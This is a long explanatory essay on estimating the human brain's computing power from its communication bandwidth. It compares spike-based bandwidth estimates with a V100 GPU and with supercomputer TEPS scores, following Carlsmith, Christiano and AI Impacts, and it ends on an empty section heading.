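# Estimating the brain's computing power from its communication bandwidth

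## What is being estimated, and the argument in outline

Researchers who compare brains with computers usually ask how many floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) it would take to match a human brain. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two decimal-like numbers. The Nvidia V100, a 2017 graphics processor often used in these comparisons, runs at about 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in machine learning.

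One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to start with how much information it moves from place to place. If the ratio of computation to communication is roughly the same in brains as in computers, the brain's communication can be used to estimate its computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, called this the communication method. Two published estimates use this method. One is about 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other is 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

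### Why forecasters wanted the figure

Forecasters wanted to estimate the brain's computing power because the estimate seemed to let them predict when machines would become intelligent. In 1970, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the mathematician I. J. Good took an existing estimate of the brain's size, about 10^12 neurons, assumed that electronic parts would keep shrinking, and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later made the best-known forecasts of this type, in which the key date is when affordable hardware matches the brain's computing power.

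The obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without software. Moravec and Kurzweil both saw this and offered further arguments. Carlsmith restates the objection for machine learning, where developers must train a system before they can use it, and training means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about 5 million games. But this also gave the brain figure a new use, because the compute needed to run a system is a major factor in the compute needed to train it. Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra was working out when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. She needed a FLOP/s figure for the brain as an input.

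The figure is still in use. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, estimates the computing needed for the hardest tasks by raising Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the same 10^15 to estimate how many minds the world's computers could run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction and the caveat that the question of how much the brain computes "has no canonical answer". *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. Given this spread, even a rough new line of evidence would be useful.

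### What "enough to match the brain" means

Carlsmith explains the question with an analogy. A builder wants to know whether a pile of bricks is enough to bridge a river, and the only example nearby is an old bridge. If the old bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks and learn that this many are enough, though a cleverer design might need far fewer. If it is steel, the builder has to work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. It makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to without saying more about what one wants to know.

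A given number of FLOP/s is enough to match the brain if a computer with that much processing power could perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. This criterion concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs, not whether the computer would be conscious.

The budget is therefore not a count of events in the brain. Brains do not do arithmetic on floating point numbers, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out, so any figure involves a translation. Counting "operations" in a looser sense doesn't help either. Ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than signals cross from one neuron to the next, and anyone who counts one kind of event needs to justify leaving out the other.

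Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is the right budget, a machine with that much arithmetic but very little bandwidth will not match the brain. This assumption matters more for the communication method than for others, because the method tries to infer FLOP/s from bandwidth, one of the resources the definition assumes to be plentiful.

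A useful check on any such inference is to apply the same standard to a machine that performs FLOPs, where it should count one FLOP for each FLOP the machine performs. For a V100, it should give 10^14 FLOP/s, not the far larger number needed to imitate every transistor. The check comes from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, who suggested this general type of argument to Carlsmith. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* gives his reasoning.

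### Spikes, bytes and links

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons. A neuron signals by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down its axon, the long output fibre. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. In a summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which is lower than many earlier writers assumed, and that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Each spike therefore reaches thousands of synapses, a number called the neuron's fan-out. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second for the whole brain.

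Bandwidth is the amount of information a system can move per second over a given distance, in bytes per second. The distance matters because it is harder to send data far than to send it nearby. A V100 exchanges data with its own memory at about 10^12 bytes per second (its memory bandwidth) and with other chips at about 3×10^11 (its off-chip bandwidth). In the brain, about 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the thick bundle that joins the two halves, while other connections stay local. The idea of bandwidth starts to break down at very short distances because, as Christiano observes, a multiplication itself consists mostly of moving information around.

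A machine's compute-to-bandwidth ratio is its FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth, in FLOP per byte. In 16-bit arithmetic, the V100 performs about 100 FLOP for each byte of memory bandwidth and about 330 for each byte of off-chip bandwidth. The chip does far fewer 64-bit operations per second, so its ratio in 64-bit arithmetic is much lower. A ratio therefore means little unless the type of bandwidth and the number precision are specified.

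Supercomputer engineers also measure communication in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the benchmark, a machine searches outward from a starting point in a very large random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. The record in November 2014 was 2.3×10^13 TEPS, held by the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) notes that the brain is itself a network. If neurons are points and synapses are links, each synaptic event counts as one traversal.

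### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. The mechanistic method counts the brain's parts and events and assigns FLOPs to each. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the FLOP/s required for that part to the whole brain. The limit method calculates a ceiling of about 7×10^21 FLOP/s from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The communication method uses the brain's bandwidth as evidence of its computing power.

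Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, and its range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is the baseline for comparing the other estimates. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each of 10^11 neurons fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives the same range. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

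### The argument in two premises

Carlsmith gives the communication method roughly this form:

1. The brain's communication profile is X. That is, it moves so many bytes per second over short distances, so many over long ones, and so on.
2. If a system's communication profile is X, then Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match its task performance.

It follows that Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain.

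Premise 1 is a claim about anatomy and physiology. Establishing it requires specifying which signals carry the traffic, how much information a spike holds and how far spikes travel. It also requires deciding whether a spike that reaches several thousand synapses counts once or several thousand times. That choice alone can change the answer by more than a factor of a thousand, and the computer must be measured the same way.

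Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2, which combines several claims. The ratio of computation to communication in computers must be steady enough for us to estimate one from the other. If the ratio depends on the task, the brain's tasks must resemble the ones computers are designed for. The ratio must also hold for the brain, which is made of different materials by a different process. The usual reason for thinking it does is that chip designers and evolution both had to divide limited energy and space between computing and moving data. Finally, the brain must not have a way of computing that takes so little energy or space that it can do an unusual amount of computation on each bit it receives.

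None of this is obviously false, but very little of it had support when the two estimates appeared. AI Impacts, which converted TEPS to FLOP/s, says it had not investigated how similar the ratio between them in brains is likely to be to the ratio in computers.

### Why go by way of communication

The main appeal of this approach is that spikes are easier to count than operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) claims that communication in the brain is "much easier" to estimate than computation. Spikes seem to account for most long-distance communication, and the information in them is fairly easy to quantify. But nobody knows in detail how the brain represents the computations it performs, so nobody knows which operations to count.

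Bandwidth also matters even if the inference to FLOP/s fails. A computer that simulates the brain neuron by neuron must pass along at least as many signals as the neurons do, however fast its arithmetic. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) find in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal-scale brains. But a system that performed the same tasks in a different way from the brain might move much less information.

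A communication estimate can also serve as a partial check on the usual computation estimates. AI Impacts describes it as relatively independent of them, but the two share inputs. The AI Impacts figure for the brain's TEPS is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate, and the mechanistic method starts from the same product. If the firing rate is wrong by a factor of ten, both estimates move together. The communication method differs in using a multiplier that comes from real machines instead of models of neurons.

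### How strong a conclusion

A good deal turns on how one reads the word "probably" in premise 2.

A computer can do a great deal of useful computation while communicating very little. Christiano mentions a unit that receives a logical formula and reports whether anything satisfies it, which can take an enormous amount of computation. The most ambitious reading of the argument, that no system with the brain's communication profile could make use of more than Y FLOP/s, is therefore false as a general claim about computers. To establish Y as a strict upper bound for the brain, one would have to show that nothing in the brain works like that unit.

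On a more modest reading, Y is a best guess, so someone who knew only the brain's bandwidth should center their estimate near Y. This is close to what Christiano proposes, and the "only" is important because neuroscientists do know other things about the brain. On the most modest reading, Y is a weak consideration that slightly shifts an estimate based mainly on other evidence. Carlsmith treats it this way. He says he has not vetted the communication estimates and does not put much weight on them, though he thinks the approach may well prove helpful on further investigation.

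The conclusion depends heavily on how the communication method's result is interpreted. Suppose the method gives 10^14 FLOP/s. If that were a strict upper bound, it would rule out the top three of the four orders of magnitude in the mechanistic range, including Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15. If it were a best guess with the same weight as Carlsmith's figure, the combined estimate would be about 3×10^14, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If it were only weak evidence, the estimate would stay close to 10^15.

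## How much information the brain moves

The first premise requires an estimate, in bytes per second, of how much information the brain sends over each distance. Christiano gets these estimates by assuming that a spike carries information only through its timing, since a neuron's spikes otherwise look much alike.

### Christiano's estimate

Suppose a neuron fires once per second on average, and the timing of its spikes matters to the nearest millisecond. Each spike can then fall in any of about 1,000 one-millisecond slots. Specifying the slot takes log2(1000) ≈ 10 bits, so the neuron's axon carries about 10 bits per second.

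With 10^11 neurons at 10 bits per second each, the total is 10^12 bits per second, or about 10^11 bytes per second. This matches Christiano's figure for short-distance communication, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million others nearby. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he drew on estimates of the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites (a neuron's branching input fibres).

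One estimate of the brain's long-distance traffic starts from the roughly 10^8 axons that cross the corpus callosum. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 10^9 bits, or about 10^8 bytes, per second. The estimate's bound for all long-distance traffic is ten times higher, at 10^9 bytes per second.

That margin is necessary. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that there are 200 to 250 million callosal fibres, and about as many again in the tracts that link areas within each hemisphere. Together these fibres would carry about 6×10^8 bytes per second. But they make up only about 50,000 km of the brain's 150,000 to 180,000 km of long, insulated fibre. If the remaining fibres are also about 10 cm long, there are 1.5 to 1.8 billion long fibres in all, and they carry about 2×10^9 bytes per second. Christiano's bound is therefore about the right order of magnitude, though possibly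 a little low. AI Impacts is less confident in its total for long fibres than in its other figures.

Christiano matches the brain's bandwidths to a chip's by how much stored information each kind of connection can reach. Ten million neurons have 10^10 to 10^11 synapses. At about one byte per synapse, that is close to the 3×10^10 bytes of memory on a V100, so he compares short-distance traffic with the V100's memory bandwidth. Long-distance axons reach the rest of the brain, much as links between chips reach the rest of a cluster, so he compares them with off-chip bandwidth. The V100 has more bandwidth in both comparisons, by a factor of about 10 at short distances and about 300 at long ones.

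### What a spike carries

The 10 bits come from a shortcut, which pretends that exactly one spike arrives each second and that only its position is in doubt. In fact a neuron may fire several times in a second or not at all. Shannon's formula for entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a signal is, covers this. Treat each millisecond as a separate draw in which a spike occurs with probability p. The entropy of each draw, in bits, is

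H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

At one spike per second, p is 0.001 and H is 0.0114 bits. A second contains 1,000 draws, so the neuron's output has an entropy of 11.4 bits per second, or 11.4 bits per spike, slightly more than the shortcut gave.

Making the timing a thousand times more precise, with slots of one microsecond, lowers p to 10^-6 and raises the entropy to 21.4 bits per spike. The information does not quite double, because each doubling of the number of slots adds only one bit per spike.

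Neuroscientists disagree about how precise spike timing is. *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli* (Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues, 2008) found that spike timing in the motion-sensitive neurons of flies carries information at sub-millisecond resolution. *Error correction and improved precision of spike timing in converging cortical networks* (Levi, Spivak and colleagues, 2022) measured a precision of several milliseconds in stimulated cortical neurons in mice. At 5 milliseconds the formula gives 9.1 bits per spike, so this disagreement changes the estimate by little more than a factor of two.

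A bigger problem is that entropy includes all variation in a neuron's output, even noise. Experimenters estimate the noise by presenting the same stimulus many times and measuring how much the response varies between repeats. Subtracting the noise from the total entropy gives the information the spikes carry about the stimulus, so the total is an upper bound on that information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the measured information at about 2 bits per spike, across many species and a wide range of firing rates.

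The optic nerve has about a million axons, and strong stimuli can drive them at about 50 spikes per second. At that rate, the entropy formula with millisecond slots gives an upper limit of almost 290 megabits per second. At 2 bits per spike, the nerve carries about 100 megabits per second, roughly a third of that limit.

An estimate of 2 bits per spike may be too low for the brain as a whole. *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) collects published values ranging from 0.01 to 10 bits per spike. Rare spikes also tend to carry more information each, because they are more surprising (*Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency*), and most neurons in the brain fire rarely. Finally, Martins and colleagues cite work in which the shape of the spike carried information as well as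 its timing, which raised the total at 10 spikes per second from about 50 bits per second to about 200. If that holds generally, 2 bits per spike would become about 8. Christiano's 10 bits per spike is best read as a reasonable upper estimate.

### How often neurons fire

Precision enters the estimate through a logarithm, but the firing rate enters almost in proportion, so it matters far more.

The strongest estimates of how often neurons spike are based on the brain's energy use. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Carlsmith reports that Lennie got only 0.94 even with parameters that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses, and that Lennie found an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

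AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* extends the cortical estimate of 0.16 spikes per second to the whole brain. The cortex has about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate, the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or about 0.29 spikes per second. A cruder calculation in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, based on a brain power of about 10 watts, gives about 1 spike per second.

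Electrode recordings usually give higher firing rates, but they tend to miss neurons that hardly ever fire, which may make up 90% of the total in some areas. Zheng and Meister use a typical cortical rate of a few spikes per second, which at 2 bits per spike comes to about 10 bits per second per neuron. Christiano also gets about 10 bits per second, partly by coincidence, because he assumes more bits per spike and fewer spikes.

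The table gives the whole-brain total for several firing rates, with 10^11 neurons, millisecond slots and each spike counted once.

| Spikes per neuron per second | Basis | Entropy, bits per spike | Total at that entropy, bytes/s | Total at 2 bits per spike, bytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Lennie's figure for the cortex | 14.1 | 3×10^10 | 4×10^9 |
| 0.29 | Lennie's figure extended to the whole brain | 13.2 | 5×10^10 | 7×10^9 |
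| 1 | Christiano's assumption | 11.4 | 1.4×10^11 | 2.5×10^10 |
| 2 | High estimate for the whole brain | 10.4 | 2.6×10^11 | 5×10^10 |
| 100 | Every neuron firing fast at once | 4.7 | 6×10^12 | 2.5×10^12 |

The energy-based spike rate and the measured information per spike give an estimate that the brain moves about 7×10^9 bytes per second over short distances, roughly a fifteenth of Christiano's figure.

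Uneven activity across neurons lowers the total further. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites studies of several cortical areas in which a small minority of neurons fires most of the spikes. If a tenth of all neurons fired ten times per second and the rest were silent, the average rate would still be one spike per second, but the average entropy per neuron would drop from 11.4 bits per second to about 8.

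### Counting synaptic events

AI Impacts counts links and not bytes. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2×10^14, and at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second that makes 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 synaptic events per second, or TEPS. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Only traffic between neurons counts. This leaves out signals within a neuron, so the figure may be too low.
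- The average synapse receives spikes at the rate at which the average neuron fires. If neurons with many synapses fire more slowly than others, the true total is lower.
- A spike crossing a synapse is equivalent to a computer following one link in the benchmark. One of the researchers expected any difference in information content to be less than about a factor of two, but they had not investigated it.
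- The brain's network is similar enough to the benchmark's. The largest benchmark networks have about 2×10^12 points, some twenty times the number of neurons, but each point has only about 32 links. A neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting inputs and outputs. AI Impacts argues that what matters most is how many links the machine follows, and that the difficulty of following each one grows only with the logarithm of their number.

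Martins and colleagues estimated 4.3×10^15 synaptic events per second, about seven times the top of the AI Impacts range. Nearly all of the difference comes from firing rates. Their figures for the cortex, 3×10^15 events per second across 1.6×10^14 synapses, imply that the average synapse receives about 18 spikes per second. Lennie estimated that an average of 13 would take more energy than the entire body uses, so the lower AI Impacts range is much more credible.

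### One message or thousands

Martins and colleagues also estimate that the brain moves 5.5×10^16 bits per second, or about 7×10^15 bytes per second. This is more than 50,000 times Christiano's short-distance figure. They use higher firing rates, which explains a factor of ten or twenty. Almost all of the rest comes from counting each spike once for every synapse it reaches.

The argument for counting a neuron's signal only once is that its synapses all receive identical copies. Anyone who knew when the neuron fired and how its axon branches could work out what arrived at each synapse, so the extra copies add no information. Martins and colleagues concede in a footnote that recording at every synapse might give redundant data, because thousands of synapses share one spiking neuron. They count every synapse anyway, arguing that synapses process the signals they receive, so a record of the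 neurons' output alone would miss part of what the brain does.

The argument for counting a spike's thousands of copies separately is that each one goes to a different place and has a different effect there. A conventional simulation reads a synapse's strength, or weight, from memory whenever a spike arrives. At one byte per weight, 10^14 synaptic events per second would take 10^14 bytes per second of memory traffic, about a hundred times what a V100 GPU can supply. The brain doesn't need this traffic because each synapse stores its own weight.

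Whether to count spikes or synaptic events depends on the machine figure used for comparison. TEPS counts every link, even when thousands start from the same point, so the matching brain figure is the number of synaptic events. Off-chip bandwidth corresponds better to the number of spikes, since a long axon can carry a spike across the brain once and branch at the far end. Memory bandwidth fits neither count well, because much of the traffic between a chip and its memory in machine learning is weights, and Christiano's 10^11 bytes per second includes none. This makes his short-distance comparison considerably less reliable than his long-distance one.

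Communication and computation are hard to tell apart at the synapse. When a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's weight. In the simplest model that Carlsmith considers, this is one addition, and so one FLOP. AI Impacts counts the same event as communication, while the mechanistic method counts it as arithmetic. Measuring the brain's ratio of computation to communication at this scale would therefore partly compare a quantity with itself. Chips have the same problem. Carlsmith notes that one might also count the very short-distance traffic between arithmetic units in some chips, such as Google's TPU.

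### Other channels

Besides sending spikes, neurons signal by releasing neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that diffuse through the space between cells. This signaling is slow and infrequent. According to Carlsmith's sources, it can take several hundred spikes to release a single packet. Because neuropeptide signals change slowly, they can convey little information per second, and they tend to convey the same information to a whole group of cells.

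Much the same goes for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They are about as numerous as neurons, but much of their signalling takes seconds, and AI Impacts concludes that they might raise the brain's signalling capacity by a small factor. The electric fields that active neurons create shift their neighbours' voltage by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron needs a shift of about 15 millivolts to fire. Carlsmith is less sure about gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly from one cell into another. They are faster than ordinary synapses, but much rarer. Christiano adds that the brain would be unlikely to devote so much energy and space to axons if it had a better way to communicate.

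This is persuasive for long distances, but over short ones, signals other than spikes can carry a lot of information. The eye's light-sensitive cone cells signal with a continuously varying voltage, and Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, 27 times Christiano's figure for an average axon. The 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, more than ten times what the optic nerve carries. Dendrites also carry continuously varying signals. Christiano allows for more traffic at very short range but does not quantify it.

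### Average traffic and peak capacity

The V100's 10^12 bytes per second is its maximum memory bandwidth, while Christiano's 10^11 is the average rate at which the brain's neurons send data. An axon that spikes once per second is idle in 99.9% of one-millisecond slots.

Individual neurons can fire far faster than their average rate. After a spike, a neuron needs a millisecond or two before it can fire again, and AI Impacts infers a limit of 250 to 1,000 spikes per second from this recovery time. If every neuron fired 100 times per second, the entropy formula would give the brain 6×10^12 bytes per second, about 40 times its average traffic. At short distances, the V100 would go from ten times ahead of the brain to six times behind.

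But the brain could not sustain even two spikes per second from every neuron, according to Lennie's estimates of the energy each spike uses. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that the energy available to each neuron leaves little room for large changes in activity. Some neurons can fire quickly for a while if most of the others do not.

A model of cortical neurons by Toby Berger and William Levy, reviewed in *Information Theory and Cognition*, gives a more realistic capacity of about 15 to 50 bits per second per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 to 6×10^11 bytes per second, so the V100 would still move about 2 to 5 times as much.

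Which correction is fair depends on whether the unused capacity could be used elsewhere. Any part of a program can use a chip's memory bandwidth, but an idle axon in the visual cortex cannot carry traffic for the motor cortex, so the brain could never use the sum of all its axons' peak rates. The sustainable figure is therefore the better match for a chip, and it changes the short-distance comparison by a factor of 2 to 6 rather than 40. In the long-distance comparison, the V100's off-chip bandwidth would still be about seven times greater even if every long axon fired 100 times per second at once, which would raise Christiano's estimate from 10^9 to about 4×10^10 bytes per second.

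## The two published estimates

Both published estimates compare the number of messages sent in the brain with the performance of real machines. Paul Christiano counted spikes and used a single graphics chip, the V100, for comparison. AI Impacts counted synaptic events and used eight supercomputers. Their results differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

### One brain and one chip

By Christiano's estimates, the V100 moves about 10 times as much information per second as the brain over short distances and about 300 times as much over long ones. If the V100 performs 10^14 FLOP/s, how many FLOP/s should we guess the brain performs?

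In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano says that if two computers are comparable on one dimension, such as communication, and nobody can measure how they compare on any other, the median guess should be that they are comparable on the other dimensions too. He thinks it would be strange to have a strong view about which is better.

Carlsmith illustrates the rule with two cheesecakes, one baked by Bob and one by Maria. A taster who has tried only the crusts finds them about equally good. The taster should guess that Bob and Maria are about equally good cooks, and therefore that their fillings are about equally good.

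Part of this reasoning is symmetry. If we know nothing that favors either machine, we have no reason to guess that one is better. This argument doesn't depend on the bandwidth figures. As Carlsmith remarks, it would be odd to favor one of two computers even if all we knew was that both were green. By symmetry alone, the median guess for the brain would have been the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s before anyone estimated the brain's bandwidth, and the same argument would equally support the speed of a pocket calculator.

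Bandwidth is relevant to estimating computing power only if it reflects the skill of whoever designed the machine. The brain's designer is evolution, so the argument needs evolution's success with axons to be a sign of its success with whatever does the computing.

The argument also works only if the two machines are of similar size, and the choice of a single V100 is somewhat arbitrary because computers vary in size. Had Christiano compared the brain with a server containing eight V100s, the server would have exceeded the brain's bandwidth by even more, and "comparable or less" would have meant 8×10^14 FLOP/s or less. Christiano does match the chip's memory to the information stored in the synapses that a neuron's short-distance connections can reach, but that is a reason to compare the two bandwidths, not to treat one chip as equal to a whole brain.

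Since the V100 outperforms the brain on both kinds of communication, Christiano infers that someone who knew nothing else about the brain might expect its computing capacity to be at most comparable to the V100's. The published figure of 10^14 FLOP/s or less comes from this inference.

### What the V100's proportions give

A ratio avoids the problem of size. Eight V100s have eight times the FLOP/s of one and eight times the memory bandwidth, so the number of FLOP per byte stays the same. Applying the V100's two ratios strictly to the brain, the one for memory bandwidth at short distances and the one for off-chip bandwidth at long ones, gives

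10^11 bytes/s × 100 FLOP/byte = 10^13 FLOP/s

from short-distance traffic, and

10^9 bytes/s × 330 FLOP/byte ≈ 3×10^11 FLOP/s

from long-distance traffic. These results are 10 and 300 times lower than the published ceiling.

The published figure is looser because the argument from skill does not support strict proportion. If Bob's crust is a tenth as good as Maria's, his filling is probably worse than hers, but we shouldn't expect it to be exactly a tenth as good. Crust is an imperfect guide to filling, so the best guess is between a tenth as good and equally good. For short-distance traffic, the same reasoning puts the brain between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Strict proportion requires the stronger assumption that the brain and the V100 have the same ratio of communication to computing power.

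The two strict results are evidence against that assumption. If the brain were a scaled-down V100, both kinds of bandwidth would give the same answer, but they differ by a factor of 30. The V100's memory bandwidth is only about three times its off-chip bandwidth, whereas the brain's short-distance traffic is 100 times its long-distance traffic. This difference makes it hard to be confident that brains and chips divide resources between communication and computation in the same way.

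The long-distance result, 3×10^11 FLOP/s, is also very low in absolute terms, at three FLOP per second for each neuron. If the brain has 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses and each neuron fires once per second, this is one FLOP for every 600 to 1,000 synaptic events. The short-distance result gives one FLOP for every 18 to 32 events.

Carlsmith does not rule out budgets this small. He finds it plausible that fewer than 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough, because neurons are noisy and redundant and a good model might not need to represent each one. Without this argument from neuroscience, however, a result of one FLOP per thousand synaptic events looks more like a sign that the comparison is flawed.

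The short-distance result is 7×10^11 FLOP/s with the lower figure for the brain's bandwidth, 7×10^9 bytes per second, which combines the energy-based firing rate with 2 bits per spike. With the sustainable capacity of 2 to 6×10^11 bytes per second, it is 2 to 6×10^13 FLOP/s. These results differ by almost a factor of a hundred, but all are below 10^14, so "10^14 or less" holds despite the uncertainty about spikes. It might not hold if the comparison used a measure other than bandwidth.

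### Memory and power

Carlsmith raises this complication himself. A taster who also knows that Maria's topping is much worse than Bob's should take that into account. So a full comparison between a brain and a V100 should include every dimension on which we can compare them, such as memory and power.

Suppose the brain stores what it knows in the strengths of its synapses. Each synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits, according to a 2015 study that Carlsmith cites, which he rounds to one byte. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the brain would then hold 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A V100 holds 3×10^10 bytes, so it would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to match the brain's memory. Carlsmith observes that this suggests a corresponding increase in the FLOP/s we attribute to the brain, but he doesn't calculate it. That many V100s perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s.

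The brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a tenth of the V100's 300. For each resource, the table gives the FLOP/s the brain would have if its ratio of FLOP/s to that resource were the same as the V100's.

| Resource | V100 | Brain | Brain as a number of V100s | Implied FLOP/s (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance communication | 3×10^11 bytes/s | 10^9 bytes/s | 1/300 | 3×10^11 |
| Power | 300 W | 20 W | 1/15 | 7×10^12 |
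| Short-distance communication | 10^12 bytes/s | 10^11 bytes/s | 1/10 | 10^13 |
| Memory | 3×10^10 bytes | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 |

The answers span seven orders of magnitude, so anyone relying on the communication rows needs a reason to prefer them to the memory row.

A V100 can read its entire memory about 30 times per second, but a synapse receives a spike only about once per second, and perhaps less. The brain uses each stored item less often, so it probably performs far fewer FLOP/s per stored byte than a V100. Correcting for this at one spike per second lowers the memory result by a factor of about 30, to between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s, which is still at least a hundred times the published ceiling.

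The brain's power consumption is harder to interpret. At the V100's efficiency, 20 watts would support 7×10^12 FLOP/s, which agrees well with the short-distance result. But evolution has also fitted several thousand V100s' worth of memory into a fifteenth of one V100's power budget. If it can do that, it might well be better than human engineers at computation too, in which case the brain could have much more than 10^14 FLOP/s.

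The V100 comparison supports a ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s only for someone who considers bandwidth alone, a condition Christiano states explicitly. He adds that even if other evidence puts the brain's FLOP/s higher, the communication estimates are plausibly more robust, and they give a different indication of how powerful the brain is relative to our computers.

### Eight supercomputers

AI Impacts took its ratio from a larger group of machines and measured communication in TEPS, or links followed per second. It explains its method in *The cost of TEPS*.

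The Graph 500 ranks computers by TEPS. It began in 2010 and had covered 183 machines when AI Impacts consulted it. AI Impacts used the top eight, all of which also appeared in the Top 500, the better-known ranking of supercomputers by FLOP/s. Each machine therefore had both a communication score and a computation score.

The scores were not directly comparable because many of the machines used only some of their processor cores in the Graph 500 test. AI Impacts therefore multiplied each machine's FLOP/s by the fraction of its cores used in the test, and called the result "scaled" FLOP/s.

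Without this adjustment, Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that had used only 6% of its cores, would appear to have about 16 times as many FLOP per TEPS. Sequoia and Mira, two American machines of the same IBM design, had used all their cores and needed no adjustment. The adjustment assumes that FLOP/s rises in proportion to the number of cores, which AI Impacts considered reasonable but did not check thoroughly.

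After scaling, the eight machines achieved between 1 and 2 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. The median was 1.9 billion and the mean 1.7 billion. Turned upside down, the median is

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 1.9×10^9 TEPS ≈ 530 FLOP per TEPS,

and the mean is about 590. AI Impacts then multiplied by its estimate for the brain, 0.18 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS:

- 0.18×10^14 TEPS × 530 ≈ 0.9×10^16 FLOP/s
- 6.4×10^14 TEPS × 530 ≈ 34×10^16 FLOP/s

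Carlsmith rounds this range to 10^16 to 3×10^17.

The ratio varies by only a factor of two across eight supercomputers, which seems encouraging, but the sample is small and the machines were not all independent designs. AI Impacts notes that IBM's Blue Gene/Q model dominated the top of the Graph 500 list, and three of the five machines whose prices it found were Blue Gene/Qs. Machines of the same design will naturally have similar ratios.

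The selection may also bias the ratio, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Computers at the top of a list for following links are presumably better than average at it, so a typical supercomputer would have more FLOP per TEPS, and the brain estimate would be higher. The one machine that AI Impacts checked outside the sample fits this guess. It was a Kepler graphics processor with about 10^9 TEPS and 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1,000 FLOP per TEPS. But one graphics processor isn't much evidence, and a factor of two is small for estimates of this kind.

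The ratio also depends on how the machines are programmed and used, not just on their hardware. The best Graph 500 score rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude in the benchmark's first two years, partly because engineers were testing existing machines for the first time. But Sequoia and Mira had both been tested by June 2012 and scored higher later, so people had also learned to write better software for the benchmark or to use the machines differently. Using the June 2012 scores in the same conversion would have given a higher ratio of FLOP to TEPS for those two machines, and so a higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

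The ratio of 530 FLOP per TEPS combines scores from two different tests. Following a link requires looking up an address in memory and perhaps sending a short message to another processor, but hardly any floating point arithmetic. The FLOP/s scores come from a test in which the computer solves a large system of equations. The 530 FLOP is therefore the arithmetic the machine could have done in the time it takes to follow one link, if it had been running a different program. Applying the ratio to the brain assumes that the brain has spare capacity for arithmetic in the same proportion to its communication.

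### Where the gap comes from

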